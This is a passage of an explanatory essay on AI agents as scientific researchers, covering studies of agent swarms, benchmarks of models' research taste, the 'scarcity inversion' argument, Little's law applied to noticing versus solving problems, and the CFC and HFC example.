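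Agents can also work on a much larger scale. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), two researchers gave groups of agents a scope, sometimes a whole field, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months, and until it is done nobody knows how many of the questions were worth asking.

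Most systems that people call autonomous start after the problem has been identified. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes its system as fully autonomous, but a human expert supplies the problem. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that people still set the company's research priorities. METR assessed the agents inside four leading AI companies in early 2026 and saw no sign that any company let the agents decide its research agenda or budget.

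### How good are the questions?

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave six AI models seven recent papers about language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time. Separate agents then ran nearly all of them. Three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty rated the proposals, and no human did. They rated 194 of the 415 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73, or 18 percent of the total, as also going beyond the original paper in a way that was not obvious. Proposing and running five experiments cost about $15 when one agent did the proposing, so even proposals that meet this stricter standard are cheap to produce.

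The models were worse at telling which of their proposals were best. Their first choice was the auditors' favourite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that this was better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.

Tests against human judgment also show a gap between models and researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points.

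*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested whether eight models could pick the next step that a paper's own authors had recommended over a plausible alternative. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. The models scored from 45 to 67.5 percent. Always picking the option that most resembled the rest of the paper would have scored 80 percent.

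These tests treat human choices as the standard, but a model that disagrees with researchers may have found something they missed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by giving models the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collecting more than 90,000 proposals, and comparing them with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the human papers only 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. In a blind review, experts rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest, so most of these were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked ones. However, some of the six models were small and cheap, and experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

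Training may narrow the gap. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results were more accurate than leading models at predicting which of two ideas would work better. That skill depends on having a score to predict. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns of the McNamara fallacy in choosing problems, the mistake of attending to what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest. For example, no score that a refrigerator company kept in 1960 would have led anyone to look for ozone damage in the stratosphere.

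### The scarcity inversion

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer, and asks what would then hold science back. In what he calls the scarcity inversion, reasoning would become plentiful and four other things would become scarce by comparison: the selection of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, the validation of claims, and institutions with the authority to act and the duty to answer for what they do.

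He gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut these to forty. The programme picks six to make, and only two fit into the schedule of the instrument that tests them. If the agents proposed a million compositions, the instrument would still have room for only two. The choice of the two might improve, but someone might also have to decide between the material scientists would learn most from and the one an urgent project needs.

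He himself raises the serious objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that inference can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or public authority.

The reply is convincing, but it narrows the claim. Selection and validation stay scarce only where they depend on missing measurements or on somebody's authority, so the basic limits are physical access and authority. When a decision needs authority, the delay usually comes from getting people with different aims to accept it, since an official can sign it in a minute.

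DeBardeleben also warns that efficient selection can produce a list of projects that each look sensible but all rest on the same mistake. He therefore wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn their assumptions. For over forty years, it would have been worth testing the assumption that CFCs were harmless because they hardly react with anything.

### An empty list of known problems

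A rule from the study of queues makes it possible to compare faster solving with faster noticing. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, gives the average number of open problems:

open problems = rate of identification × time to solution.

It holds for long-run averages, provided the backlog doesn't keep growing. Suppose a city learns of 20 leaks in its water pipes each week and takes five weeks to repair each one. It then has 100 known leaks on its list at any time. If it could repair leaks instantly, the list would be empty.

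The list doesn't include leaks that nobody has noticed. If each leak runs underground for ten weeks before anyone notices it, the same law gives 20 × 10 = 200 unnoticed leaks.

| | Unnoticed leaks | Known leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Instant repair | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Noticing in one week, repair in five | 20 | 100 | 120 |

In this example, better sensors in the pipes would save more water than instant repairs. They would also make the city look worse at first, because they would add about 180 hidden leaks to the list of open problems. Such a list can be long because people are finding problems quickly, or short because nobody is looking for them.

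### Solutions that create problems

Even if every known problem were solved, new ones would soon appear. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that problems are inevitable but can be solved with the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature forbid a solution. In his view, all knowledge contains errors, and every solution puts people in a new situation with problems they could not have had before.

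CFCs fit his argument well. They solved the problem of poisonous refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. Many manufacturers then replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but trap heat. Kilogram for kilogram, the most common HFC warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as carbon dioxide.

New problems can be smaller than the ones they replace. HFCs trap heat, but most trap less than the CFCs they replaced, so the change helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. Deutsch's argument gives a reason to expect a steady supply of problems, but it is compatible with people becoming better off.

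The speed of such a chain depends on how quickly people notice problems as well as how quickly they solve them. Suppose every solution creates one new problem, which does harm for 40 years before anyone notices it. People who solved each problem the moment they identified it would still be living with an unnoticed one at all times. People identified the problem with HFCs quickly, and the Kyoto Protocol already listed them as greenhouse gases in 1997, but governments took until 2016 to agree on a worldwide plan to reduce them.
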